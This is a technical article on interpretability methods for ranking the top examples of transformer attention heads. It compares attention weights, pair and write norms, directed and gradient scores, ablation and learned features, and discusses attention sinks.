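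The scores of the other tokens changed much less. Cunningham and Muça Cirone used entropy to measure how widely each head's scores were spread over the tokens. With the first token included, entropy rose from 1.21 for attention weights to 2.30 for pair norms. Without it, entropy was nearly the same for both, at 2.61 and 2.58. Entropy doesn't show which tokens score highest, so the ranking of the other tokens could still have changed.

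They also tested how well each score predicts a token's contribution to the attention layer's output, using a measure of contribution that accounts for direction. Over all tokens, attention weight alone explained 5.5% of the variance, and attention weight multiplied by relative length explained 48.9%. Without the first token, the figures were 44.9% and 57.9%, so most of the improvement came from correcting the first token's score. Some improvement was to be expected, because length is one of the factors in their measure of contribution.

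It is less clear how often the pair norm would reorder ordinary tokens within one head. In *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention*, Mudarisov, Petrova and colleagues (2026) found that value vectors other than the first token's had nearly constant lengths. In most heads, the coefficient of variation was about 0.02 to 0.03, roughly a tenth of BERT's average. With so little variation, the pair norm would rank ordinary tokens in almost the same order as attention weight.

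However, Mudarisov and colleagues measured lengths before applying W_O, which could introduce more variation. Cunningham and Muça Cirone measured after W_O and found that lengths varied substantially even among pairs with the same attention weight. But they pooled pairs from every head and layer, so some of that variation may be between heads rather than within them. *Reformulating KV Cache Eviction Problem for Long-Context LLM Inference* (2026) compares the sizes of attention weights and transformed values for a short run of tokens in a Mistral model. A few tokens are high on both, but the overall patterns differ significantly. This also suggests that length adds information, though we can't tell from so few tokens how often it would change the ranking of a head's top examples.

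Ranking tokens by the pair norm doesn't always move a sink out of first place, either. For each query position, Mudarisov and colleagues found the token with the largest product of attention weight and value length, again before W_O. They then recorded which kind of token this was most often in each head. It was most often the first token in about 60% of the heads in Llama-3.2-1B and 51% in Gemma-7B. In about 70% of the heads in Llama-2-7B, it was most often neither the first token nor the current one.

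A sink can have the highest pair norm at a position even though its vector is short. Suppose it gets 0.7 of the attention and its vector has length 0.1, while every other vector has length 1. Its pair norm is the product, 0.07. If the remaining attention is spread evenly over 100 tokens, each of them has a pair norm of only 0.003. But elsewhere in the corpus, the head may give 0.9 of its attention to an ordinary word, which then has a pair norm of 0.9. Ranking passages by their highest pair norm would put this second passage well ahead of the first, whereas their highest attention weights, 0.9 and 0.7, are much closer. Ranking by pair norm can therefore keep sinks out of the top examples even in a head where they usually have the highest pair norm at individual positions.

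Cunningham and Muça Cirone also tested whether the pair norm finds tokens that matter to the model's predictions. They averaged the scores each token received from later positions, then set the transformed values of the highest-scoring tokens to zero throughout the model. In a second test, they did the same to the lowest-scoring tokens. If a score is good, the first test should do a lot of damage and the second should do little. They ran both tests on four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and the pair norm generally did better than attention weight.

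The main version of these tests did not remove sinks, because deleting them damages the model out of proportion to their meaning. This excludes the tokens on which the two scores disagree most, so the result is evidence that multiplying by length also helps among ordinary tokens, where the other studies give less reason to expect a difference.

The gain from taking values into account may be modest, though. *Behavior-Preserving KV Cache Compression* (2026) includes a comparison of several scores with the actual change in Llama-3.1-8B's predictions after removing tokens from its cache. A score based on attention had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the actual change. One that also used the value vectors to estimate the error in the attention output reached 0.53. (That score is not the pair norm, but it draws on the same kind of information.)

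In Cunningham and Muça Cirone's tests, the largest improvement came from adding direction to the score, which the pair norm ignores.

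## The case for ranking by the head's whole write

The pair norm measures one token's term in a head's output, but the head sums these terms and adds only the total, w_i, to the residual stream. Suppose a head's terms all lie along one line, and they are 3 and −1 at one position and 1 and 1 at another. Both writes are 2, so later layers get the same thing from the head. The largest pair norm, though, is 3 at the first position and 1 at the second. A score meant to measure how much the head contributed should treat these positions alike, as the write norm does.

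By itself, the argument that only sums matter would also support scoring the whole layer. An appendix to *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* points out that the model adds up all the heads in a layer before anything reaches the residual stream, so two heads can cancel each other just as two tokens can. The best reason to score heads separately is that the aim is to explain a single head. In most models, w_i is exactly what the stream would lose at that point if someone deleted the head and left the rest of the layer alone. That makes it a natural measure of the head's contribution, though not of that contribution's later effects.

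### How far pair norms can overstate a write

The triangle inequality sets an upper limit on the write norm:

‖w_i‖ ≤ Σ_j a_ij‖f(x_j)‖

The two sides are equal only if all the nonzero terms point in the same direction. The write norm also has a lower limit when one token dominates. If one pair norm is 5 and the others total 1, the write norm is between 4 and 6, whatever the directions. The write norm is therefore close to the largest pair norm when one token supplies most of the output, but the two can differ a lot when many tokens supply similar amounts.

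How much they differ depends on the angles between the terms. If p_j is the pair norm of token j and θ_jk is the angle between the terms from tokens j and k, then

‖w_i‖² = Σ_j p_j² + 2 Σ_{j<k} p_j p_k cos θ_jk

Take a head that spreads its attention evenly over 50 tokens, each with a transformed value of length 1. Every pair norm is 0.02, and they add up to 1. The write norm could be anywhere from 0 to 1:

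| Directions of the 50 terms | Write norm |
|---|---|
| All the same | 1 |
| Slightly aligned (a cosine of 0.1 between any two) | 0.34 |
| All at right angles | 0.14 |
| Half one way, half the opposite way | 0 |

The sum of the pair norms can be misleading even when the terms don't oppose each other. If the terms are at right angles, the sum overstates the size of the write by a factor of seven. This is a more realistic worry than exact cancellation, because unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space tend to be close to right angles.

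The largest pair norm has the opposite fault, since it is 0.02 in every row. If a single token at another position supplied a term of length 0.1 and the others supplied nothing, ranking by largest pair norm would put that position well ahead of all four, while ranking by write norm would put it behind the first three. A head that gathers a little from each of many tokens, perhaps to track the topic or tone of a passage, could have large writes without any large pair norms. It makes sense that Liu and colleagues searched for heads that respond to narrative using the length of the head's output rather than a score for pairs.

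### The two norms in OpenAI's Transformer Debugger

OpenAI's *transformer-debugger* (2024) is a tool for finding which parts of a small language model are responsible for a particular behaviour. It can compute both the pair norm and the write norm, but its names for them are confusing. The code calls the pair norm, which is the attention weight times ‖W_O V‖, the "attention write norm". It calls the write norm the attention write norm "per sequence token".

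The code uses the same function to measure length in both cases. For the pair score, it applies the function to each token's value vector and multiplies the result by the attention weight. For the per-token score, it starts from the weighted sum of the value vectors, so any cancellation has already happened by the time it measures the length. A comment in the code warns that the length of the summed write will be less than the sum of the pairwise norms. (It can also be equal. At the first token, which attends only to itself, there is just one term.)

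OpenAI also published top examples for attention heads along with the tool. The code for testing explanations loads its GPT-2 Small examples from a folder that is named after the attention write norm and organised by token pair. OpenAI therefore ranked these examples by pair norm rather than by the length of the head's whole write, which the score's name might suggest.

That choice fits the kind of explanation OpenAI wanted. In the code, a language model uses a proposed explanation of a head to judge whether the head "activates" for a marked pair of tokens. A score for whole positions wouldn't provide these pairs. So the release is a precedent for using pair norms to explain what a head connects, but it provides little evidence about which score better measures the head's contribution.

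### Writes that hardly change

A write can be large without depending much on the text. In a model with value biases, every write includes the constant vector b_V W_O. If that vector is long, the write norm will be high even when the head moves very little information from the tokens it attends to.

An attention sink can produce a similar constant in a model without biases. Since the first position attends only to itself, a special token that always comes first has the same transformed value in every text. A head that usually attends to that token will add almost the same vector each time. The vector is often short, but it can still be large compared with the head's other writes.

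Elhage and colleagues leave biases out of their analysis, noting that in attention-only models biases mostly amount to fixed adjustments to the scores of the possible next tokens. These adjustments can affect the model's predictions, but they can't explain why a head treats one passage differently from another, which is usually what someone reading top examples wants to know.

The remedy is to subtract the head's average write before measuring the length. The score becomes ‖w_i − w̄‖, where w̄ is the mean of the head's writes over the whole dataset. Here is a small example with two-dimensional writes at four positions, whose mean is (10, 0):

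| Position | Write | Write norm | Difference from the mean | Mean-subtracted norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (12, 0) | **12** | (2, 0) | 2 |
| B | (11, 4) | 11.7 | (1, 4) | **4.1** |
| C | (11, −4) | 11.7 | (1, −4) | **4.1** |
| D | (6, 0) | 6 | (−4, 0) | 4 |

Position A has the largest write but the smallest difference from the mean, because its write is a slightly larger version of what the head adds everywhere. Once the mean is subtracted, B and C rank highest because their writes have components in the second dimension, with opposite signs. D moves up from last place because the head adds much less there than usual.

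Adding a constant vector to every write shifts the mean write w̄ by the same vector, so the mean-subtracted norm stays the same regardless of which bias term contains the constant.

Subtracting the mean can also reverse a ranking. Suppose a head adds the same vector of length 10 at 90% of positions and nothing at the rest. Its mean write has length 9, so the difference from the mean has length 1 where the head adds the vector and length 9 where it adds nothing. The top examples would all be positions where the head adds nothing. These exceptions to the head's normal behaviour are worth knowing about, but a reader who mistook them for its strongest responses would conclude the opposite of what it does. For a head with a large mean write, it is safer to read both the ranking with the mean subtracted and the one without.

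The mean also depends on the dataset. If a head does one thing in computer code and another in prose, its mean write over a mixed corpus may not resemble its usual write in either.

### Length that later layers don't use

The next normalization may remove part of a write that counts toward its length. In GPT-2, layer normalization subtracts the average of a vector's entries from each entry before rescaling the vector. The subtraction completely removes a write of (3, 3, 3, 3) but leaves (3, −3, 3, −3) unchanged, although both have a length of 6. To exclude the removed part, a researcher can subtract the average of each write's entries from every entry before taking its length. This correction is separate from subtracting w̄, which is an average over positions. Many recent models rescale without subtracting the average entry, so the full length is relevant for them.

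A large write can also remove information instead of adding it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads free up space in the residual stream by reading what earlier layers put there and writing its negative. The write norm gives an erasing write the same score as an informative one of equal length. Telling them apart requires comparing the write's direction with what was already in the stream.

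### When to divide by the size of the residual stream

Normalization rescales the stream before the next block uses it, so a write's influence depends partly on how much else the stream contains. *The AI safety puzzle everyone avoids*, a forum post, criticizes most interpretability tools for measuring a component's contribution before normalization. It argues for tracking the rescaled contributions instead, because these affect the output.

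The correction for the next block uses s_i, the residual stream at position i after the attention layer has added its output. Normalization scales s_i to a length of about √d, where d is its number of dimensions, before any learned multipliers are applied. The head's part of the result then has a length of about √d × ‖w_i‖/‖s_i‖. In GPT-2 Small, √d is about 27.7, so a write of length 5 comes to about 2.8 if the stream has length 50, but only 0.28 if the stream has length 500. Since √d is the same everywhere in a model, ranking by ‖w_i‖/‖s_i‖ is enough.

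This ratio is most useful for comparing heads in different layers. *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass* examines how the stream's length increases from layer to layer, mainly in GPT2-XL. Layer normalization gives each layer an input of standard size, so a longer stream doesn't automatically produce longer writes. A write that is large relative to the stream in an early layer could therefore be negligible if a head in a late layer made one of the same size.

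Another option is to compare a head's output with that of the other heads in its layer. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* divides a head's average output length by the average for all heads in the same layer, because raw sizes vary so much between layers. In Llama-3.2-3B, for example, an average value-vector length of 1.0 might be the highest of any head in the first layer but the lowest in the last. Dividing by the layer average is a sensible way to compare heads, but it is less suitable for choosing one head's examples. A passage could move up the list just because the other heads had smaller outputs on it.

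The argument for dividing is also weaker for a single head's examples, since they all come from the same layer. Dividing can still change the ranking if the stream's length varies a lot between positions. A write of 6 in a stream of length 100 ranks above a write of 5 in a stream of length 50 by raw size, but below it by ratio (0.06 against 0.1). The ratio is a better guide to how much the write changes the next block's input, but raw size better shows when the head itself produces a large output, which is closer to what most people want from top examples.

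The ratio also needs care when a head's write erases part of the stream. Suppose the stream has length 50 and a head adds a vector of length 40 in the opposite direction. If no other head adds anything, the stream shrinks to length 10, and the ratio is 40/10 = 4. Dividing by the stream's length before the attention layer gives 40/50 = 0.8. Both figures are correct, but ranking by the first could fill the top of the list with erasures simply because they leave a short stream.

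No single ratio works for all later layers, either. A head in layer 5 may matter mainly to a head in layer 20, and other components will have added much more to the stream by then. The later head may also read only a small part of the stream. Elhage and colleagues point out that heads often work with just 64 or 128 dimensions and can write to parts of the stream that don't overlap. A write that is small compared with the whole stream could still make up nearly all of the part that a later head reads.

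### Models that normalize after attention

Some models also rescale the attention layer's output before adding it to the residual stream. OLMo 2, from the Allen Institute for AI, normalizes the output of each attention layer instead of its input. Google's Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 normalize both. In these models, the vector w_i is not exactly what the head adds to the stream.

The normalization comes after the sum over heads. If u_i is the sum of all the heads' writes at position i, the layer adds g ⊙ u_i / r_i to the stream. Here r_i is the root mean square of the entries of u_i, g is a vector of learned multipliers, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. Since u_i is a sum, it is still possible to separate out one head's part:

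g ⊙ w_i / r_i

But r_i depends on every head in the layer. Suppose a head's write has length 2, and the other heads' writes add up to a vector at right angles to it. If that vector has length 1.5, the total has length 2.5, and the head's write is 0.8 times as long as the total. If the vector has length 4.8 instead, the total has length 5.2, and the proportion falls to 0.38. With equal multipliers, the head contributes about twice as much in the first case, although its write is the same length in both.

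If two heads nearly cancel each other, u_i gets shorter, r_i falls, and the normalization enlarges what the remaining heads wrote. Doubling every head's write would leave the vector that the layer adds unchanged.

For these models, ranking by the length of g ⊙ w_i / r_i makes more sense than ranking by ‖w_i‖. This requires the outputs of all the heads in the layer, but the model computes those anyway. Dividing by the average output length of the layer's heads would be a rough substitute, because averaging lengths ignores direction and so misses any cancellation between the heads.

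Deleting a head would change r_i, and with it the contributions of all the other heads, so the head's rescaled write is not exactly what the stream would lose. The simple link between a head's write and its removal is part of this score's appeal, but it holds only approximately in OLMo 2 and Gemma.

### Which token was responsible?

The main objection to ranking by the write norm is that it doesn't show where the information came from. If a head has a write of length 8 at the 300th token of a passage, any of the first 300 tokens could have supplied it. Readers usually want an explanation such as "attends from an acronym to the phrase it stands for", which they can't get from a list of positions.

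Choosing examples and displaying them are separate jobs, so a researcher can rank positions by write norm and then show the pair norms for every token at each chosen position. A token that supplies most of the write will stand out. If 50 tokens contribute similar amounts, the display will be nearly flat, showing that the head averages over many tokens. Ranking by the largest pair norm would probably have left that position out. OpenAI's tool already computes the write norms and pair norms this procedure needs.

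The write norm is also easy to collect at scale. A 500-token passage has 125,250 permitted pairs but only 500 writes per head. Many fast implementations of attention don't store the full matrix of weights, and a researcher can compute the write norm without it. The researcher then needs the pair norms only for the few positions among the top examples.

Displaying pair norms doesn't completely solve the problem, because they can highlight terms that cancel. Suppose one token supplies +6 along some direction, another supplies −5, and a third supplies 4 at right angles to both. The first two sum to +1, so the write has a length of about 4.1, and nearly all of it comes from the third token. But the pair norms are 6, 5 and 4, which puts that token last. Cancellation shortens the write, so ranking by write norm makes such cases less common near the top of the list, but it can't rule them out. To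 reflect the third token's contribution, the display would have to show how much of each term points along the final write.

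## The case for measuring direction or effect instead of size

The attention weight and both norms don't measure the direction of a write. Later layers respond to particular directions in the residual stream, so a long write can have almost no effect while a short one determines the next token. Suppose a later component reads a single direction of GPT-2 Small's 768-dimensional stream. A write of length 10 in a random direction will typically have a projection of about 10/√768, or 0.36, onto that direction. A write of length 1 in that direction changes what the component reads by nearly three times as much, but ranks far lower by write norm.

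The alternative is to choose a direction d and measure how far each write extends along it. This directed score is a dot product:

d · w_i = Σ_j a_ij d · f(x_j)

Each term on the right is the contribution of one key position. Unlike pair norms, the terms add up exactly to the score for the whole write. A term can also be negative, which means the token moved the write away from d.

This split solves the display problem in the earlier example, where two tokens supplied +6 and −5 along one direction and a third supplied 4 at right angles. If d is a vector of length 1 along the write, the contributions are about 1.5, −1.2 and 3.9, so the third token correctly comes first. With this choice of d, the directed score equals the write norm, so positions rank the same as they do by write norm. To get a different ranking, a researcher has to take d from something the model does with the write.

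### A word's output direction

After its last layer, a language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, by taking the dot product of the residual stream with an output vector for that token. If d is the output vector for "Mary", the directed score measures how much a head directly adds to the logit for "Mary", ignoring the normalization just before the dot product.

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, used this score to study how GPT-2 Small continues text like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. The three heads that pushed most strongly towards the right name, numbered 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 by layer and head, were called "name mover heads", and their average attention weight on it was 0.59. To check that these heads copy whatever name they attend to, Wang and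 colleagues compared the attention weight on each name with the dot product of the head's output and that name's output vector, and found a correlation above 0.81 over 500 examples.

With a correlation that high, attention weight would put these examples in much the same order as the directed score. This favours the simpler score, at least for these heads and sentences. But Wang and colleagues also found two heads, 10.7 and 11.10, that attend to names in the same way but make the attended name less likely. Attention weights and norms are never negative, so they cannot distinguish a head that promotes a name from one that suppresses it.

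A single word's output vector can be misleading, because raising every logit by the same amount leaves the probabilities unchanged. A head that raises the logits of "Mary" and "John" equally scores well on "Mary" without helping the model choose between them. A better d for this task is Mary's output vector minus John's. It corresponds to the difference between the two logits, which Wang and colleagues used to measure the whole model. That difference averaged 3.56 in favour of the right name.

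Output vectors are also the wrong directions to measure along for heads that work through other heads. In the same sentences, heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 attend to the second "John" and change the name movers' queries so that the name movers attend less to "John". These four heads have a large effect on the answer, but mostly through directions that affect the name movers' queries, and those directions needn't resemble any name's output vector. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) still uses this grouping of heads as its reference account of the task.

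### The gradient of a prediction

A gradient can supply a direction for either kind of head. It is the vector of rates at which some chosen number changes as each entry of the residual stream changes. OpenAI's Transformer Debugger, which also computes the norms, uses gradients to measure what its code calls "direct effects". The code in *neuron_explainer/activations/derived_scalars/direct_effects.py* computes the gradient of a later component's activation with respect to the residual stream just before that component, then takes the dot product of this gradient with the vector an earlier component adds to the stream. For attention heads, the code can also keep the key positions separate, which splits the effect by source token.

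By default, the chosen number is a function of the output logits, but a user can start from an activation inside the model instead. OpenAI lists a question for each option: why the model produces one token and not another, and why a head attends to a particular token. The second option would suit the four heads that change the name movers' queries.

The gradient usually differs from position to position, so a position can rank high because the model is sensitive there, even if the head's write is ordinary. The gradient also describes small changes, and removing a write may be a large one. Suppose the chosen number is the log probability of the correct token, the model gives that token a probability of 0.999, and the head's only effect is to raise that token's logit by 3. The log probability changes at a rate of 1 − 0.999 = 0.001 per unit of logit, so the head's score is 0.003. Removing the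 head would lower the probability to about 0.98 and the log probability by 0.019, about six times the score. A difference between two logits avoids this particular problem because it doesn't level off as the model becomes more certain.

### Directions learned from the model

Researchers can also find directions by training a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild a vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained one for every attention layer of GPT-2 Small, using the outputs of all the layer's heads together before the output matrix. Apart from a constant and a cutoff at zero, a feature's activation is a directed score summed over heads. If the attention weights are held fixed, that score is also a sum of contributions from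 each source token.

A top example is then a position where one feature activates especially strongly. For each feature, Kissane and colleagues show the passages with the highest activations, samples from lower ranges, and the source tokens that contributed most. One feature activates on the second "black" in a passage that contained "blackboard" earlier, and it promotes "board" as the next token. They sampled 30 features from each layer of GPT-2 and judged about 80% of them interpretable.

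They also tested a "board" feature from a smaller model against a simple rule for finding such repetitions. The feature matched the rule closely at high activations, but some examples at low activations did not fit, so the highest-activating examples alone make the feature look more precise than it is.

The features also helped separate a head's behaviours. Kissane and colleagues examined the ten features that drew most heavily on each of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads. All ten were closely related for only 14 heads, which suggests that about 90% of the heads do at least two different things. Head 10.2 had features for copying digits and for completing web addresses. On artificial text for each task, ablating this head hurt performance more than ablating any other head in the layer.

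Each feature has its own list of examples, so a common behaviour can't crowd out the others as it can in a single ranking for the whole head.

Features can also reveal small differences between heads. In layer 5, they suggested that head 5.1 specializes in repetitions where at least two preceding tokens match, while head 5.5 needs only one. Kissane and colleagues tested this by changing real examples so that only one token matched. Head 5.1's average attention to the token that should come next fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5's remained at 0.43.

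### Ranking by the effect of ablation

An ablation measures the effect of a head's output without requiring a choice of direction. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) used one to choose examples for L10H7, the head that Wang and colleagues had found writing against names (10.7). It replaced the head's contribution with its average (mean ablation) and looked for the positions in a large collection of web text where this most increased the model's loss, its error in predicting the next token.

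McDougall and colleagues sampled from the top 5% of positions for head L10H7, which accounted for half of the head's total reduction in loss. In 80% of the sampled examples, earlier layers were predicting a word already in the text, and L10H7 attended back to that word and lowered its logit. After "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier layers predict another "love". The head suppresses it, which makes "war" more likely. They call this "copy suppression".

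To count as copy suppression, an example had to meet three conditions:

- A token from the text was among the ten leading predictions just before the head.
- It was one of the two tokens to which the head attended most.
- It was among the ten tokens whose logits the head lowered most.

Checking the last condition requires knowing the direction of the head's output. Without it, a reader might conclude that the head helps the model repeat words, because the head attends to the word the model is about to predict.

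McDougall and colleagues also selected pairs by attention, keeping those with a weight above 0.1. In 78% of these pairs, the attended token was among the ten whose logits the head lowered most. The conditions differ, so this figure is not directly comparable with the 80%, but it suggests that attention weight would have found suitable examples for this head, as long as the reader also checked whether the head raised or lowered the attended token's logit.

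Ranking by reduction in loss leaves out the positions where the head makes predictions worse. In GPT-2 Small, L10H7 made predictions worse at almost as many positions as it made them better, and most heads in the last three layers were directly harmful at more than a quarter of positions. Ranking by KL divergence can include both helpful and harmful positions, because it measures how much the model's probabilities change regardless of which token is correct. An article in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread similarly distinguishes a weight's "effectiveness" (the size of its effect on the outputs) from its "helpfulness" (its effect on the loss, including the sign).

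Examples with large effects may also fit a single explanation unusually well. McDougall and colleagues removed everything L10H7 does except copy suppression and measured how much of its effect remained. By KL divergence, 76.9% remained overall, but 88.1% remained in the top 1% of positions. By the absolute change in loss, only 45% remained overall. Someone who read only the top 1% would probably overestimate how completely copy suppression describes the head.

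An ablation score can be too low when other heads compensate. When McDougall and colleagues ablated the name movers, L10H7 and L11H10 had less to suppress, and this accounted for 39% of the compensation by later heads.

A short list covers less when the model's computation is spread more widely. In one case in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025), the token pairs needed to reach 80% of the total estimated effect came from more than forty heads in an ordinary model, but from five after further training to make attention sparse.

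### Replacing the head as the unit

If a head does several unrelated things, its top examples may show a mixture of them, whichever score is used. Some researchers therefore train smaller units to reproduce an attention layer's output and choose examples for those units instead.

He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, replace each layer with thousands of small heads that each write along one fixed direction. In Pythia-160M, a small open model, about 6,000 units take the place of a layer's 12 heads, and 64 are active at each position. A unit's write is a number z_i times a direction of length 1, where

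z_i = Σ_j a_ij v_j

and each v_j is a single number instead of a value vector. The choice between size and direction then largely disappears. The directed score is z_i, and the write norm is its absolute value.

For each unit, He and colleagues show the 16 positions with the highest z_i, along with the contribution a_ij v_j of each source token. Choosing examples by attention weight instead would work poorly. In Pythia, each group of 64 units shares the same query and key matrices, so all 64 have the same attention weights and would get the same top examples.

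The units can be very narrow. When Llama-3.1-8B processes "36+62=", three units move information about the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 meets all three conditions. Each unit's top examples would probably be easy to describe, but a reader would need all three lists to see how the model identifies the number.

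Jermyn and colleagues developed multi-token transcoders, which keep the original model's attention weights. A transcoder activates features at each source token, then moves each feature's activation to other positions using that feature's own mixture of the layer's attention patterns. A top example therefore has both a source position, where the feature becomes active, and a destination, where its activation arrives. A sparse autoencoder on the layer's output has activations only at the destination. One transcoder feature attends to surprising items in a sequence, such as a few 2s in a long list of 1s.

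When Jermyn and colleagues restricted each feature to one head, the transcoder usually needed two to four times as many active features for the same accuracy. They took this as moderate evidence that some behaviours involve several heads. A study by He and colleagues found that about a quarter of its units drew on more than one head. One unit that predicts a repeated "you" drew almost equally on two heads, but both were recognizable induction heads on their own. Luger and colleagues say that nobody has yet confirmed a case in a real language model of a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any single head but clear when several are combined. The results so far support separating a head's behaviours more than they support giving up on heads altogether.

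Luger and colleagues also point out that sparse autoencoders, multi-token transcoders and low-rank sparse attention all give each feature a single output direction, which can split one general behaviour into many features. Kissane and colleagues found hundreds of features that each predict the repetition of one particular token. The top examples for the "board" feature are clear, but they don't show that the same head can copy many other words. Ranking examples using the head's whole output would be more likely to put different words in one list.

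Low-rank attention units are becoming easier to inspect. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* now includes them in its diagrams of how Qwen3-1.7B produces a prediction.

### What a chosen direction can miss

The main drawback of a directed score is that someone has to choose the direction d first. A head in GPT-2 Small can write in 64 independent directions. The write norm responds to all of them, but a directed score is zero for anything the head writes at right angles to d.

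L10H7 illustrates the risk. In sentences about Mary and John, the natural directions to measure were those of the names, and the head appeared to write against names. On general web text, McDougall and colleagues found that names were only one case. They calculated what the head would write if it attended entirely to a given token, and for 84.7% of GPT-2's vocabulary, that token was among the ten the head suppressed most. A ranking that used only name directions could not have shown that the head suppresses other tokens too.

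Learned features reduce the risk because nobody has to think of each direction in advance. Wang and colleagues knew that some heads passed on a signal about the position of the repeated name, but they could not say exactly what it was. The features that Kissane and colleagues examined suggested an answer that few people would have guessed, which was whether the name had first appeared before or after the word "and". To test it, they replaced the relevant layers' outputs at the repeated name with outputs from altered sentences. Changing the names and adding filler text, while keeping the order around "and", preserved 93% of the difference between the two names' logits. Changing only "and" to "alongside" preserved 43%. (Both figures are relative to deleting those outputs.)

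A dictionary of features can still be incomplete. When Kissane and colleagues replaced a layer's output with the autoencoder's reconstruction, they avoided between 76% and 99% of the increase in loss that deleting the output would cause, depending on the layer. Anything missing from the reconstruction has no feature, and so no list of top examples. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) also notes problems with stability and identifiability, meaning that training may not settle on one set of directions. Even a good output feature doesn't explain why the head attended where it did.

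Ablation requires choosing an outcome to measure, though not a direction. A head that prepares information for a much later sentence may barely change the next token's probability, so it would rank low if that were the only outcome measured.

Norms require neither choice, so they are useful for finding candidate directions. A researcher can collect a head's largest writes, look for groups that point in similar directions, and use each group's average as d in a second ranking. The second ranking would find more examples of each behaviour, including those whose writes are too short to rank high by norm. The first step would still miss any behaviour whose writes are always short.

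## Does heavy attention to a sink token mean the head is idle?

Attention sinks are tokens that draw heavy attention though they carry little meaning. They are usually the first token of a text, but full stops, line breaks and words such as "and" can be sinks too. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) notes that sinks persist even in strings of random tokens, so a text's content can't be the main reason for them. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, lists sinks among the things that make transformers hard to interpret.

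Ranking by attention weight puts a position that attends heavily to a sink token among the head's top examples, but ranking by value-weighted attention or by the size of the head's output puts it near the bottom if the sink's transformed value vector has a small norm. Which ranking is more useful depends on what heads do when they attend to sinks.

### The no-operation hypothesis

Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, ran BERT on 1,000 Wikipedia segments of up to 128 tokens, each containing two [SEP] separators. In layers 6 to 10, more than half of the attention went to the separators, compared with about 1/64 if attention were spread evenly.

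Clark and colleagues suggested that attending to [SEP] is a "no-op", a programming term for an instruction that does nothing, for use when the head's job doesn't apply. Head 8-10, for example, attends from a direct object to its verb, and it picks the right verb 86.8% of the time. From words that aren't nouns, it mostly attends to [SEP]. If [SEP] instead gathered a summary of the paragraph for other tokens to read, it would have to attend to the paragraph, but at [SEP] the heads gave over 90% of their attention to the separators themselves.

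To investigate further, they measured how quickly BERT's loss changes as each attention weight changes. The head's write is a weighted sum, so this gradient has a simple form:

∂L/∂a_ij = g_i · f(x_j)

Here L is the loss and g_i is its gradient with respect to the head's write at position i. From layer 5 onwards, where attention to [SEP] becomes heavy, the gradient of the loss with respect to the attention weight on [SEP] was very small. Either the transformed value vectors at [SEP] were short, or they pointed in directions that didn't affect the loss. Kobayashi and colleagues later found short vectors at [SEP], which favours the first explanation.

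The gradient describes a change in one weight while the others stay fixed, which can't happen under softmax. If attention moves from [SEP] to word k, the loss changes at a rate of g_i · (f(x_k) − f(x_SEP)), which can be large even if the [SEP] term is zero. So the gradients support the view that [SEP] supplies very little, but they don't show that the weight on [SEP] is unimportant, because that weight keeps attention away from words that would add something.

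### How sink tokens come to have near-zero values

Attention weights sum to 1, so a head with nothing to fetch still has to attend somewhere. Its write can be small only if the terms cancel or if the attended tokens have short transformed values. When nearly all the attention goes to one token, the rest can't cancel much. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, derive a limit on the length of the sink's vector. If the sink gets at least 1 − ε of the attention, no transformed value is longer than V, and the write is no longer than δ, then

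‖f(x_sink)‖ ≤ (δ + εV) / (1 − ε)

For example, if the sink gets 0.95 of the attention, the longest transformed value has length 1, and the head's output has length 0.05, then the sink's transformed value has a length of at most about 0.105.

*Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (Guo, Pai and colleagues, 2024) studies how training produces such a vector in a small model with one layer and a single head. The model learned to continue strings of characters. Usually the next character depended only on the current one, so the feedforward block could handle the prediction alone. But after the triggers "t", "e" and space, the next character was a copy of the character before the trigger, so predicting it required the attention head. After training, the head attended to the previous character at these triggers and to the start token everywhere else. The start token had the shortest transformed value.

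Guo and colleagues explain this as two processes that reinforce each other:

- Where the head isn't needed, anything it adds makes the prediction worse. Training therefore moves attention towards the token that adds the least.
- Once many positions attend to that token, the head adds whatever its value contains at all of them. Training therefore shrinks the value.

In a simplified version of the model, the sink's raw attention score provably grows as half the logarithm of training time if the sink's value is held small and constant. In the same simplified model, very heavy attention provably drives the sink's value toward a vector that raises every possible next character's logit by the same amount. This leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the head does nothing even though the vector isn't exactly zero.

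The full model had nearly solved its task after 1,000 training steps, but the sink kept growing long afterwards. When Guo and colleagues replaced softmax with a function whose outputs needn't sum to 1, no sink formed. They also examined saved versions of OLMo-7B, a full-size language model. In layer 24, the share of attention going to the first token and the full stop rose to between 0.9 and 1 early in training. These tokens' value vectors then shrank until they were much smaller than those of other tokens.

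In large models, the first token's residual stream vector usually has a few enormous entries, called massive activations. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* reports that in Llama-2-7B, the length of this vector jumps at the same layer where the sink appears. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also traces massive activations to a single layer and finds that their direction barely changes after it.

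*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) explains how normalization makes such a vector nearly the same whatever the first token is. For example, if one of the vector's 4,096 entries is 1,000 and the others are about 1, normalization scales the vector to a length of 64, so the large entry becomes about 63.9 and the others about 0.06. The heads receive this nearly constant vector, so W_K can map it to a key that attracts attention and W_V can map it to a value vector close to zero.

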